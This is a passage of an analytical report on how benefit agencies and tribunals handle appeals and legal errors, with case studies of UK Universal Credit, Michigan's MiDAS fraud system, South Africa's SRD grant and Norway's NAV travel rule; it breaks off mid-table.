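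The courts and tribunals service pays for hearings out of the justice budget. The Department for Work and Pensions pays its own staff to prepare cases and attend, but some of the other costs of a wrong decision fall on the health service, councils and charities. By Thomas's figures, 308,033 appeals over a sickness benefit cost £69.9 million in 2013–14, or about £227 each. The department lost 44% of them. If it had paid the average cost of each appeal it lost, it would have paid about £31 million, far more than the cost of a small team of analysts.

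The Council's working group thinks a charge would also give the tribunal service a strong incentive to send feedback. This is doubtful, because the tribunal service has more reason to prevent avoidable appeals while it pays for them itself.

The design of the charge matters because the Department for Work and Pensions can avoid losing at a hearing by conceding first, and appeals that lapse this way don't count towards the overturn rate. The department already concedes often. Its figures show that it changed its decision before the hearing in 21% of appeals over new PIP claims and 48% of appeals over reviews of existing awards.

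The following example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 people who appeal, 600 have received a wrong decision, and the tribunal would find for only those 600. The department pays £300 for each appeal it loses at a hearing. In the last column, it also pays £150 for each one it concedes.

| What the department does | Appeals lost at a hearing | Overturn rate | Charge for losses only | Charge for losses and concessions |
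|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests every appeal | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Concedes 400 of the 600 | 200 of 600 | 33% | £60,000 | £120,000 |
| Prevents 300 of the wrong decisions, contests the rest | 300 of 700 | 43% | £90,000 | £90,000 |

If the department pays only for appeals it loses, conceding is its cheapest option. Conceding also gives it the best overturn rate, much as early settlements could make Comcare's results look better. Charging for concessions too would make preventing errors the cheapest option. That charge should be lower than the charge for losing, so that the department still has a financial reason to concede hopeless cases early.

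Early concessions are good for claimants, who could otherwise wait eight months for the money. The Council could not establish whether an official at the department checks each appeal to decide whether to concede it, and a charge would give the department a reason to do so. But the department might also make low offers. A claimant with rent to pay may accept less than a tribunal would have given her, and although she can appeal against the new decision, she would have to start the process again.

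Charging the department for appeals it loses could have worse effects. The department would save money if fewer people appealed, so it would have less reason to make appealing easier. It might also award benefit to people who don't qualify, to avoid appeals. And if the money went to the tribunal service, the tribunal's budget would depend on how often its judges ruled against the government. Paying the money to the Treasury instead would avoid this last problem.

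The department would not be at fault in some of the appeals in the bill. A charge set as an average across thousands of cases could allow for this, but someone would first have to estimate how common such appeals are. That estimate would require the department to record why it lost or conceded each appeal.

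## Universal Credit earnings: from a court ruling to changed regulations and software

The Department for Work and Pensions often fails to learn from the decisions of first-level benefit tribunals, but it can't ignore a higher court so easily. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against it in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a case about how Universal Credit counts wages. The department changed the regulations within five months and the software by August 2021. Neither change covered earlier months, so people who had already lost money had to challenge their old awards one by one.

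### How an early payday cost a claimant £184

The Department for Work and Pensions works out Universal Credit awards over monthly assessment periods, the first of which starts on the date the person became entitled. Someone whose claim began on the 30th has periods running from the 30th to the 29th, whenever her payday is. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes the figures to the department. According to the department's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the computer can then adjust the award automatically. The claimant does not have to report her pay, and no official makes a separate decision about it.

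In 2020 the computer subtracted 63% of the claimant's earnings from the maximum award for her circumstances. Parents, and people whose health limited their ability to work, had a work allowance, which was the amount they could earn each month before losing any benefit. It was £292 for people whose award included housing costs.

Problems arose when a payday fell close to the end of an assessment period. One claimant's period ran from 30 November to 29 December 2017, and her employer paid her on the last working day of each month. She received her November pay on 30 November and her December pay on Friday 29 December, so the computer counted both in that period and nothing in the next.

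The table shows the effect on a mother with invented wages of £800 a month and a maximum award of £1,000, at 2020 rates.

| | One pay packet in each period | Two in the first period, none in the second |
|---|---|---|
| First award | £1,000 − 63% of (£800 − £292) = £680 | £1,000 − 63% of (£1,600 − £292) = £176 |
| Second award | £680 | £1,000 |
| Total | £1,360 | £1,176 |

Her wages are the same in both columns, but she gets £184 less benefit in the second column. The difference is 63% of one work allowance, which she loses because she has no wages in the second period.

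This could happen several times a year. The judgment sets out the 2018 pattern for someone paid on the last day of the month whose assessment periods began on the same day. Only five of her 12 periods contained one pay packet, while three contained two and four contained none. The work allowance was then £192, so each empty period cost her £121, or about £484 over the year. Danielle Johnson, one of the claimants, put her own loss at £500.

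### The case for leaving the computer alone

Johnson earned £472 a month as a school dinner lady. She claimed on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job, because Jobcentre staff told her to apply immediately. Nobody warned her that the date could affect how much she received. The other three claimants were also single mothers. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and relied on a food bank. Claire Woods was reluctant to take a promotion because receiving the higher pay twice in one assessment period would have left her with no award. Woods's sister, whose assessment periods began on the 15th, did not have this problem.

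Claimants could not easily fix this themselves. A claimant who closed her claim and opened a new one within six months normally kept her old assessment dates, and employers would not run a separate payroll for a few people.

In April 2018 the women began judicial review proceedings instead of appealing to a tribunal. The High Court ruled in their favour in January 2019. The regulations said earnings should be "based on" the amounts a person received in the period, and the High Court thought this wording allowed adjustments. The Court of Appeal disagreed with that reading. The same rule covered bonuses, advance payments and lump sums for several months' work, and its purpose was to let a computer calculate awards without an official deciding which month each payment belonged to. The department had therefore applied its rule correctly, and the judges had to decide whether it could lawfully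 leave that rule unchanged.

The department's main argument was about cost. By September 2018 it had spent £1.3 billion on the Universal Credit computer system and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that software able to alter assessment periods would add at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of a fix at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. The officials may have had different changes in mind, but estimates this far apart are weak support for the claim that every solution would cost too much.

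Staff could also correct awards by hand, which the department said would take an hour and a half per claimant. The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 people. Correcting each person's award once would take about 127,500 hours, or roughly 75 people working full time for a year. Staff would have to repeat the work for a claimant whenever that person changed jobs.

The department also argued that any large benefit system needs clear rules, which inevitably produce some hard cases. This is a good argument in general, but the department's barrister accepted that the effect on these four women was arbitrary and that there was no policy reason for it.

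Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, could not believe that programmers were unable to solve the problem. Weekends and most bank holidays are predictable years ahead. The software could check for a payday that coincided with the end of an assessment period and, if two similar payments arrived, move the second into the next period. She noted that the department had already amended the regulations several times without "fatally upsetting the computer", a phrase Meers used as the title of his article on the case.

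She also found no evidence that anyone had told ministers about the payday problem when they approved the design. In 2012 officials had told a minister that they were working on ways to flag unusual changes in earnings. In its guidance, HMRC already asked employers who paid early to report the normal payday. If employers had done so, people with a fixed payday would not have had the problem. The benefit was meant to reward work, but it was leading some of these women to think they would be better off without a job.

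The court concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix the problem, a finding judges rarely make. The problem was common and predictable, it did serious harm, and the department could correct it without giving up any principle of the scheme. Lord Justice Underhill added that courts should not call a benefit system irrational just because it treats some people harshly.

### Correcting awards by hand, then by computer

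Three days after the judgment, the minister Will Quince told Parliament that the department would not appeal, as the House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020) records. New regulations took effect on 16 November 2020. They let the department count one of two monthly pay packets in a different assessment period, much as Rose had suggested.

*UC and 'double payment' of wages*, Hall's article for the charity CPAG, had described how the department could instead give each affected claimant one short assessment period, of perhaps two weeks, to move all her later periods away from her payday. The department would then not have to correct her award several times a year.

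At first, staff moved the payments by hand. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) record the department's admission that it would rely largely on claimants to report the double payments. The committee, which scrutinises draft benefit regulations, feared that many people would still lose their work allowance. It asked the department to publish figures at least twice a year on how many people needed an adjustment and what share of them got one. Quince replied that the department did not have the data. The department also did not plan to formally review the new regulations.

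CPAG's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* says the adjustment has been automatic since August 2021. Software could therefore make the correction after all, although moving a payment is probably a smaller change than altering assessment periods.

The new rule covers employees with regular monthly pay, including those with no work allowance, whose only problem had been uneven awards. The department said this was less than 1% of working claimants, which is hard to reconcile with the court's figure of 85,000. The department expected about 3.25 million working households to be eligible once Universal Credit was fully in place, and 1% of that is only 32,500. The figures the committee wanted would have helped show which estimate was closer.

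The old rule had also overpaid some people. For example, someone with a maximum award of £1,000, wages of £1,500 a month and no work allowance would get £55 a month if she received one pay packet in each period. If she received two in one period and none in the next, she would get nothing and then £1,000, leaving her £890 better off over the two months. The department acknowledged that such people would lose from the change, which treated everyone with monthly pay the same way.

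### Why four-weekly pay ended differently

The new regulations did not help people who receive their wages every four weeks. They get 13 pay packets a year, so one assessment period each year usually contains two. Officials told the Social Security Advisory Committee that these workers have earnings in every period, so they never lose a work allowance.

They can still lose money through the benefit cap, which limits the total benefits a household can receive. The cap does not apply in an assessment period when the claimant earns at least as much as someone working 16 hours a week on the minimum wage, which was £604 a month in 2020. Someone who worked exactly those hours at that wage received about £558 every four weeks. Although she worked enough hours all year, her recorded earnings were £46 too low in 11 of the 12 assessment periods.

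In July 2020, a month after Johnson, a High Court judge ruled that it was also irrational to treat a worker paid every four weeks this way. According to CPAG, he was applying the Johnson ruling. Hall reports in *UC: escaping the benefit cap and pay cycles* that the department won its appeal in the Court of Appeal, in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021).

The difference between the two problems helps explain the different results. Moving one payment gives a monthly employee one pay packet in every period, but a four-weekly worker has 13 pay packets, which cannot be divided evenly among 12 periods. To help four-weekly workers, the department would have to average their earnings or write a separate test for the cap. Either would depart from the principle of counting what a person actually received in the period. In Johnson, Underhill had stressed that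 correcting an early payday was consistent with this principle, because the salary fell in the "wrong" month only through the mechanics of bank payments. He had also said that the case depended on its particular circumstances.

Technical difficulty alone cannot justify the difference, because comparing four weeks' pay with a four-week threshold of £558 would be simple. A court reviewing regulations for irrationality asks whether any reasonable minister could have kept the existing rule, even if the court would prefer another. The Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) cites Pantellerisco as an example of how cautious judges must be about finding that no reasonable minister could have done so. A minister can defend a single monthly earnings threshold as a clear rule, even if it is hard on some workers, but nobody could name a policy served by counting two months' salary in one month.

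A binding ruling affects other appeals whichever side wins. The Upper Tribunal put *Secretary of State for Work & Pensions v SM* on hold to wait for the ruling in *Pantellerisco*. After the department won *Pantellerisco*, the tribunal set aside the first-level decision in *SM* and dismissed the claimant's appeal.

### Claiming money for earlier months

The 2020 regulations applied only to assessment periods that began on or after 16 November. CPAG advised people who had lost money before then to ask for mandatory reconsideration and, if the department refused, to appeal.

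The claimant in *JN* was a hospital records assistant who received no Universal Credit for four assessment periods in 2020 because two salary payments fell in each. The department agreed that her situation was the same as Johnson's, but argued that the Johnson ruling had no effect on periods before the new regulations. In February 2023 the Upper Tribunal rejected this argument, held that the old calculation had been unlawful for people in her position since at least April 2018, and ordered the department to decide her awards again. The judge pointed out that staff had already overridden the computer by hand for Johnson.

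JN's claim could have failed if *Johnson* had been an ordinary benefit appeal. Section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, often called the anti-test-case rule, applies when the Upper Tribunal or a court decides on appeal that the department has misunderstood the law. For most purposes, the correct reading then applies to other claimants only from the date of the ruling. Both sides in *JN* accepted that section 27 did not apply, because *Johnson* was a judicial review.

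Suppose the department misreads a rule and underpays a woman by £20 a week from January 2024. In January 2027 the Upper Tribunal corrects the mistake in another claimant's appeal. That claimant can recover his arrears, but the woman generally gets the extra £20 a week only from January 2027, so she loses about £3,120.

The rule protects the government from large, unexpected bills and means officials don't have to reopen years of decisions. It also means that the longer a legal mistake goes unchallenged, the more money the government keeps. Australia's payments for income apportionment were crude, but they at least gave people with old debts some money.

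### Official errors and late appeals

Claimants normally have one month to ask the department to change a decision, or up to 13 months if they have a good reason for the delay. After that they need a special ground, such as "official error". This means a mistake by the department that nobody outside it caused or materially contributed to. It excludes mistakes of law that come to light only through a later ruling by the Upper Tribunal or a higher court, so the woman in the example can't avoid section 27 by calling the department's misreading an official error.

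The Upper Tribunal's *TR & Anor v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2025) made late challenges easier in other cases. One of the two claimants, known as GD, asked the department in March 2022 to change an April 2018 decision about his sickness benefit, saying it contained an official error. The department disagreed, and a first-level tribunal refused to admit his appeal because it was years too late.

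Three Upper Tribunal judges ruled in October 2025 that GD had a right of appeal. Once the department has considered a request that raises a possible official error, the claimant can appeal, and the tribunal must decide on the full merits whether the original decision was right. The claimant can win even if there was no official error. Garden Court North's *Social security appeal rights strengthened by major appeal court decision* (2025), a note from the chambers of GD's barrister, adds that the alleged error need not be arguable.

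The judges acknowledged that people might now gain a right of appeal many years after a decision just by asking for reconsideration. They did not expect much chaos, because each claimant can appeal against the original decision only once. The Department for Work and Pensions has explained the ruling to its staff in *ADM memo 13/25* (2025). But the ruling left section 27 in place and helps only people who suspect that an old decision was wrong and know what to ask for.

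### When the department looks for the people affected

The department can also search for affected claimants itself, through a Legal Entitlements and Administrative Practices (LEAP) exercise. It began one after two Upper Tribunal rulings on the disability benefit PIP. The first, in November 2016, concerned people whose severe psychological distress makes it hard to plan or follow a journey. The second, in March 2017, concerned what it means to carry out an activity safely.

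For some claimants, this exercise, which was meant to correct old decisions, led to more years of litigation. One was TR, the other claimant in the 2025 case. The department had refused her PIP in May 2017, after both rulings. In January 2022 she accepted its invitation to have the decision reviewed, and that August it told her that the rulings did not affect her case. The first-level tribunal compared her circumstances only with the two rulings and dismissed her appeal. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a new hearing that could consider anything wrong with the 2017 decision. Its judgment discusses at least four earlier Upper Tribunal appeals from the same exercise, several of them about how much a tribunal could reconsider.

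Ministers can decide how widely officials search for people affected by a ruling. In 2020 the department was responding to a different ruling, which had found a gap in its rules on PIP for people over pension age. The department had been refusing to increase their payments for mobility problems, but the regulations did not allow it to refuse when the decision rested on new medical evidence. It chose to amend the regulations so that it could keep refusing. Officials told the Social Security Advisory Committee that they were planning a LEAP exercise for awards made before the amendment, limited to people whose mobility payments the department had held at the same level because of this restriction. A minister still had to approve the approach.

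## Michigan and South Africa: appeals against fully automated decisions

After the *Johnson* ruling, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions could override the Universal Credit computer by hand until programmers had changed it. Michigan and South Africa, by contrast, have both used software that refuses or penalises people without any official looking at the case. In Michigan, judges who heard appeals found that the software was accusing people of fraud they had not committed, but the agency kept making automatic accusations until August 2015. In South Africa, an appeal may not reveal the error because applicants can't give the tribunal new evidence.

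### How a mismatch became fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared the earnings claimants reported with the figures from their employers. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire about the difference and whether she had meant to mislead the agency. If she didn't reply within ten days, or if her answers met certain conditions in the program, MiDAS issued a fraud finding. The agency then demanded the benefit back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they stopped claiming benefits.

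Northern Express, a local newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. For example, if she had earned $200 one week and $400 the next, she would have reported $300 for each week. The total would have been right, but both weekly figures would have been wrong. A program can detect this mismatch, but the figures can't show whether she was trying to cheat. The state demanded $9,000 from Martin, who had collected $2,000 in benefits.

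The agency itself caused some of the mismatches. According to a State of Michigan press release, employers had sometimes reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. Robodebt involved much the same mistake with yearly totals.

### What the judges found

People could appeal to administrative law judges at the Michigan Administrative Hearing System. A judge could hear the claimant's explanation, which MiDAS could not, and decide whether she had intended to deceive. If a judge ruled that a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire do not prove intent, the same reasoning would apply to everyone MiDAS had accused on that basis.

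The Detroit Free Press report *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* says the judges were among the first to raise the alarm. The trade magazine Government Technology reports that their decisions and some internal records pointed to a possible cause in the data that MiDAS had taken over from a 30-year-old mainframe. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this.

The Free Press obtained records showing that the agency's managers repeatedly complained to a senior official at the hearing system, who then pressured judges he considered too critical. One judge said that he was on an agency "hit list" and that the hearing system had then barred him from fraud cases. Michigan's managers knew what the judges were saying and tried to stop them, whereas the manager of the appeals branch in Australia said she had never read the key Robodebt ruling.

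In August 2015 the agency took back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge so its own staff could review them. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) reports that by late September they had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 8%. This probably helped the claimants, who faced a long wait for a hearing, but it also meant that thousands of appeals ended without a ruling that anyone outside the agency could read.

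Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes the 8% to the state auditor and describes it as the share of appeals in which fraud was confirmed. This is probably the same figure, in which case it came from agency staff, not judges.

By September 2015 the agency had counted its own errors in a large group of appeals and found that about 92% of the accusations were wrong. The error rate may have been lower among findings nobody had challenged, since people with good cases may be more likely to appeal, but the agency could only find out by checking those findings too.

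### Checking the cases nobody had appealed

The agency published the first results more than a year later. It had reviewed 22,427 automatic findings with the US Department of Labor and decided that 20,965 did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). In August 2017 it finished a larger review of people who had received a penalty and never appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives separate figures for cases that an investigator had seen.

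| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals taken back from the judges, 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| First review of automatic findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Never appealed, decided by MiDAS alone, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Never appealed, flagged by MiDAS and passed to an investigator, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The second and third rows must overlap, because together they exceed the 53,633 automatic findings that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports for the whole period. If all these counts cover the same two years, at most a quarter of the people accused by MiDAS alone appealed.

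Unappealed findings were wrong almost as often as appealed ones. The agency could have made a good estimate of the error rate from the appeals nearly two years before it finished reopening the other cases.

The state said most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had received money they should not have, but had not intended fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier progress report, found no overpayment in 5% of the reversals. For the rest, a reversal still greatly reduced the debt. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake would owe $1,000, while someone the agency found to have committed fraud would owe $5,000.

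The agency kept using MiDAS but required staff to verify its fraud findings. The 44% reversal rate suggests that such a check can miss a great deal, because investigators had already been able to check the program's suspicions in those cases. Investigators may have received harder cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure exactly what a human check achieves.

As in Robodebt, the overall overturn rate did not show how often the automated decisions were wrong. By the state's figures, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016, while around nine in ten of the automatic fraud findings had been wrong.

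### What stopped the automatic findings

State officials refused to say how or why MiDAS had produced so many false accusations, so the order of events is the best guide to what stopped them. In April 2015 unemployed workers and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, in *Zynda*, arguing that the automatic findings denied people due process. The automatic findings ended that August, the same month the agency took the 8,500 cases back from the judges. In October the US Department of Labor told states they could not base such decisions on a computer match alone. The state auditor's reports came out in February and April 2016.

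The auditor's reports therefore came too late to have ended the automatic findings, and so did the federal guidance, though officials in Washington may have been pressing the agency in private. *Zynda* fits the timing best. The backlog of appeals may also have mattered, because the agency had to deal with thousands of cases that it was likely to lose. The number of appeals could then have helped to change the system even if no one at the agency accepted what the judges said.

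Reopening the old cases took more pressure. After the 93% figure came out, Congressman Sander Levin called the automated system a violation of federal law and demanded a review of every finding. The agency promised one, and the *Zynda* settlement made that promise legally binding in early 2017.

The auditor's second report is more relevant to the people who had not appealed. It found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. Michigan Public (2015) describes an electrician, David Vela, who learned of the accusation when he began losing a quarter of his pay every week. The agency had sent the notice to the wrong address two years earlier, so his case never reached a judge, who might have ruled for him.

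### Refunds, and then damages

The reviews led to $20.8 million in refunds, and in July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as WKAR (2017) reports. As of May 2017, the agency owed no refund in 87% of the cases it had reversed, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty.

A refund returned the money but did not compensate people for the harm done in the meantime. *Bauserman*, a class action that the lawyer Jennifer Lord filed in a state court in September 2015, sought that compensation. It covered only people whose money the state had seized since September 2012, and Lord told the Free Press that she feared people with older cases would have no remedy, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

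The state first argued that the claims were filed too late. An appeal court agreed in 2017, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from the day the state took someone's money, not the day it sent the fraud notice. This mattered for people who, like Vela, had never seen the notice. In 2022 the same court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later, nine years after it began using MiDAS to accuse people of fraud.

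### South Africa's monthly check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults under 60 who could not support themselves. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, and about 8 million people receive it. Applicants must have an income below R624 a month.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) tests this every month by computer. May (2026) interviewed Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at SASSA, for *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, an investigation for the campaign group Open Secrets. He said that SASSA sends the banks a file of names. The banks add up all the money that entered each person's account in the previous month and report who received more than R624. SASSA also looks for applicants in government databases covering tax, public salaries, student aid and unemployment insurance. If the two checks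 disagree, SASSA uses the bank's result.

The databases are often out of date. Tax records could be 18 months old, and van Vrede admitted that many people "got excluded that should not have been excluded". The bank data are recent, but they don't distinguish income from other deposits. Buhle Sibya lost her grant in January 2023 after receiving R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed poor adults who had missed at least one of three monthly payments. People who had failed the bank check described 230 deposits. Only 31 were for work, and 51 were money that belonged to someone else. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for members of her church, who sometimes paid into the respondent's account.

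Van Vrede said that when people complained about the bank check, technical staff would ask the bank whether its program had made a mistake. He thought errors were unlikely because the program simply adds up deposits. He is probably right about the addition, but Sibya objected that money for a funeral is not income, and checking the sum again would not address that objection.

### An appeal that runs the same check again

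A rejected applicant has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. She may submit only evidence she gave SASSA when she applied, and the application form lets her upload only what it asks for. Sibya therefore could not send the tribunal a letter from the undertaker.

Howson and colleagues say the appeal only repeats the same bank and database checks. They work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which is suing the government over the grant, so their account needs checking against the government's. In August 2026 the social development department's barrister told the Supreme Court of Appeal that a rejected applicant can correct her details in the relevant database, which the tribunal then checks (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The two accounts largely agree. An appeal can help someone whom the unemployment insurance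 database still lists by mistake, if she gets the entry changed, but it can't help Sibya, because her bank's record was accurate.

Appeals were more useful when the tribunal had a source that the first check lacked. Van Vrede said that SASSA first tried using bank data in appeals, to reassess people whom the databases had rejected. The tribunal could then find that someone listed as employed had no money coming in. From April 2022, however, the regulations made bank data decisive in the first check, so the tribunal had nothing new to consider.

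The biggest corrections did not depend on individual appeals. In 2020, before it had settled how appeals would work, SASSA updated the unemployment insurance data and then approved people it had rejected. According to another SASSA statement, the agency added a bank check that August, rejected about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant, and then agreed to reconsider the check after talks with the department. In April 2022 the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month. The Black Sash, a human rights organisation, went to court in June, and the government settled by raising the limit to R624 for everyone. Appeals could not have raised the limit, because the tribunal had to apply the one set in the regulations.

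### Why almost nobody wins

The department said in 2024 that it had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals, according to George Herald's *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant* (2024), but the same article gives 112,000 approvals, which is nearer 1%. Jason Brickhill, the barrister for the applicants, the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, told the appeal court that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them. One person can appeal against several monthly decisions, so the million appeals come from fewer than a million people.

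John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, told The Citizen that better data checks had excluded many appellants, and that most now realised an appeal "may not yield positive results". He apparently regarded the low success rate as a sign of careful checking, while Brickhill called it a "massive red flag".

The rate can't show which side of the argument is right. The numbers in the table below are invented. The table assumes that a tribunal with new evidence always decides correctly, and that bank and database records don't change between the first decision and the appeal.

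| Wrong refusals among 1,000 appeals | Appeals that succeed with new evidence | Appeals that succeed if the tribunal repeats the check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 330 | 330 | 0 |

Michigan's high overturn rate should have alerted managers to a problem. A low rate in South Africa should not reassure managers there, because a tribunal that repeats the automated check will uphold nearly every decision, whether or not the check is accurate. The few successful appeals may come from people whose records changed between the decision and the appeal.

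Estimates of the true error rate come from elsewhere, and none is very good. In 2021 researchers at the University of Cape Town estimated that SASSA was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people because of old employment data, but that was before the bank check became decisive. Howson and colleagues judged that 72% of their survey respondents had been wrongly excluded, but they had deliberately chosen people who had missed a payment and relied on self-reported income. SASSA could get a much better figure by randomly sampling 1,000 refused appeals and asking each person for a bank statement and an explanation of the deposits.

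### The High Court's order and the government's appeal

On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled against the government on most points. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money the person has a legal right to receive. A gift towards a funeral is therefore neither. He noted that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable, and that SASSA had described the bank check in its own reports as a blunt instrument.

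Twala also concluded that the government kept the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but budgeted for 10.5 million. National Treasury denied this motive and said the checks prevented fraud and waste. If Twala is right, even a well-informed tribunal might have had little effect on the system, since every wrong refusal helped the department stay within its budget. Human Services had a similar reason not to look closely at the Robodebt rulings.

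The judge's order declared the rules authorising both checks invalid, required SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and told the minister to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. It also deleted the word "not" from the rule on appeals, so people may submit new evidence on appeal.

The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Treasury argued that the checks could stay because a wider appeal would correct wrongful exclusions. This is reasonable for a system that makes a few mistakes, but much weaker for one that attracts a million appeals a month. If each appeal took 15 minutes, the tribunal would need about 1,600 people working full time. Someone who won would face the same check a month later, and would have to appeal again if her mother's customers had made more payments into her account. Twala added that a poor applicant could not afford to wait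 for the result.

The department's barrister warned that a court order to change the verification method would halt payments while staff redesigned the system. SASSA serves millions of people and could not interview them all every month, but it could use a form to ask only those who fail the bank check what the money was for. This would make some fraud easier, and the government would have to decide how much fraud to accept in return for fewer wrong refusals.

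Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, and the appeal suspended his order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government said carrying out the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and its plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the judgment.

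Even without the judgment, the minister could let people submit evidence when they appeal. Treasury told the High Court that the regulation could be amended, and the change would cost far less than raising the grant. Almost two years after the government conceded the point, its barrister was still defending an appeal in which the tribunal checks the databases.

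## Norway and the Netherlands: a tribunal ignored and a court that agreed with the agency

In Norway's largest benefits scandal, staff rather than software made the decisions. Officials at the welfare agency, NAV, followed written guidance that misread European law. They stopped people's benefits because they had travelled abroad, and reported some of them to the police for fraud. A tribunal began ruling against the guidance in June 2017, but NAV kept following it for two more years. An agency can therefore repeat one legal error in thousands of cases without automation if its staff all follow the same instruction.

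In the Netherlands, parents lost all their childcare benefit over small faults in their paperwork. Appeals on this point rarely helped, because the country's highest administrative court agreed with the agency's reading of the law until October 2019.

### Norway's rule on trips abroad

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of EU law to three countries outside the EU. The dispute concerned sickness benefit, a benefit for people caring for someone who is ill, and an allowance for people whose illness keeps them out of work for longer. Norwegian law requires people on these benefits to stay in Norway unless the welfare agency, NAV, lets them go abroad for a limited period. But since June 2012, an EU regulation has overridden this law and let people keep such benefits while they live or stay in another EEA country.

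NAV's circular, the guidance its staff followed, applied the regulation to people who moved abroad but not to people visiting. A woman who moved to Spain could therefore keep her sickness benefit, but a woman who spent six weeks there with her sister could lose hers. A bad translation may have contributed. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years*, the foreign ministry probably worked from the Danish text and turned "temporary stay" into "temporary place of residence".

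NAV could trace IP addresses to help find travellers, but officials decided what to do about them. NAV often went to the police if someone had received more than about 60,000 kroner (roughly €6,000) during an unreported trip. Prosecutors and judges largely relied on NAV's view of the law. Even the Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with imprisoning someone for staying in another EEA country without NAV's permission.

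According to *Blindsonen* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 2020), the report of an official inquiry, NAV estimated that summer that it had wrongly demanded money back from about 1,100 people and wrongly cut, stopped or refused benefits for about 3,000. By then, prosecutors had found legal errors in 89 criminal judgments. Courts later reversed at least 64 convictions in whole or in part.

The inquiry found that NAV's directorate had assumed somebody would challenge the circular if it was wrong, and that NAV's own appeals office or the tribunal would then correct it. But when officials accepted a challenge, they changed the decision in that case and left the circular as it was.

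In a case from 2011, NAV refused sickness benefit to a man who worked in both Norway and Spain and wanted to stay in Spain while he was ill. The National Insurance Court, the tribunal that hears appeals against NAV, agreed with the refusal. He then sued in the Court of Appeal. After consulting the ministry and the government's lawyers, NAV accepted that EEA rules on free movement entitled him to the money and paid him. It did not change the circular and, as far as the inquiry knew, never told the tribunal that its ruling had been wrong.

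### Nine rulings in 18 months

Norges offentlige utredninger (2023), a later official report on the appeals system, explains that the National Insurance Court is formally part of the administration but in practice replaces the district court. The court reviews cases on their merits, and two members usually decide each case.

On 16 June 2017 two tribunal members set aside NAV's decision about a woman who had stayed in Spain while claiming sickness benefit. They quoted the circular, doubted that it was right, and pointed out that the regulation covers people staying in another country as well as those living there. They told NAV to decide the case again with the regulation in mind. By the end of 2018 the tribunal had set aside at least nine decisions for this reason, and members had started listing the earlier rulings in new ones.

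Unlike Human Services in Robodebt, NAV had a proper procedure for reading these rulings. More than 4,000 rulings a year went back to the officials who had handled the cases, and specialists at the appeals office met to discuss any that were not routine wins. If a ruling cast doubt on a circular, the office was supposed to notify the directorate, which could then ask the ministry. The first ruling went through all these stages, but very slowly.

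| Date | What happened | Months after the first ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | The appeals office tells the directorate that the circular may be wrong | 5 |
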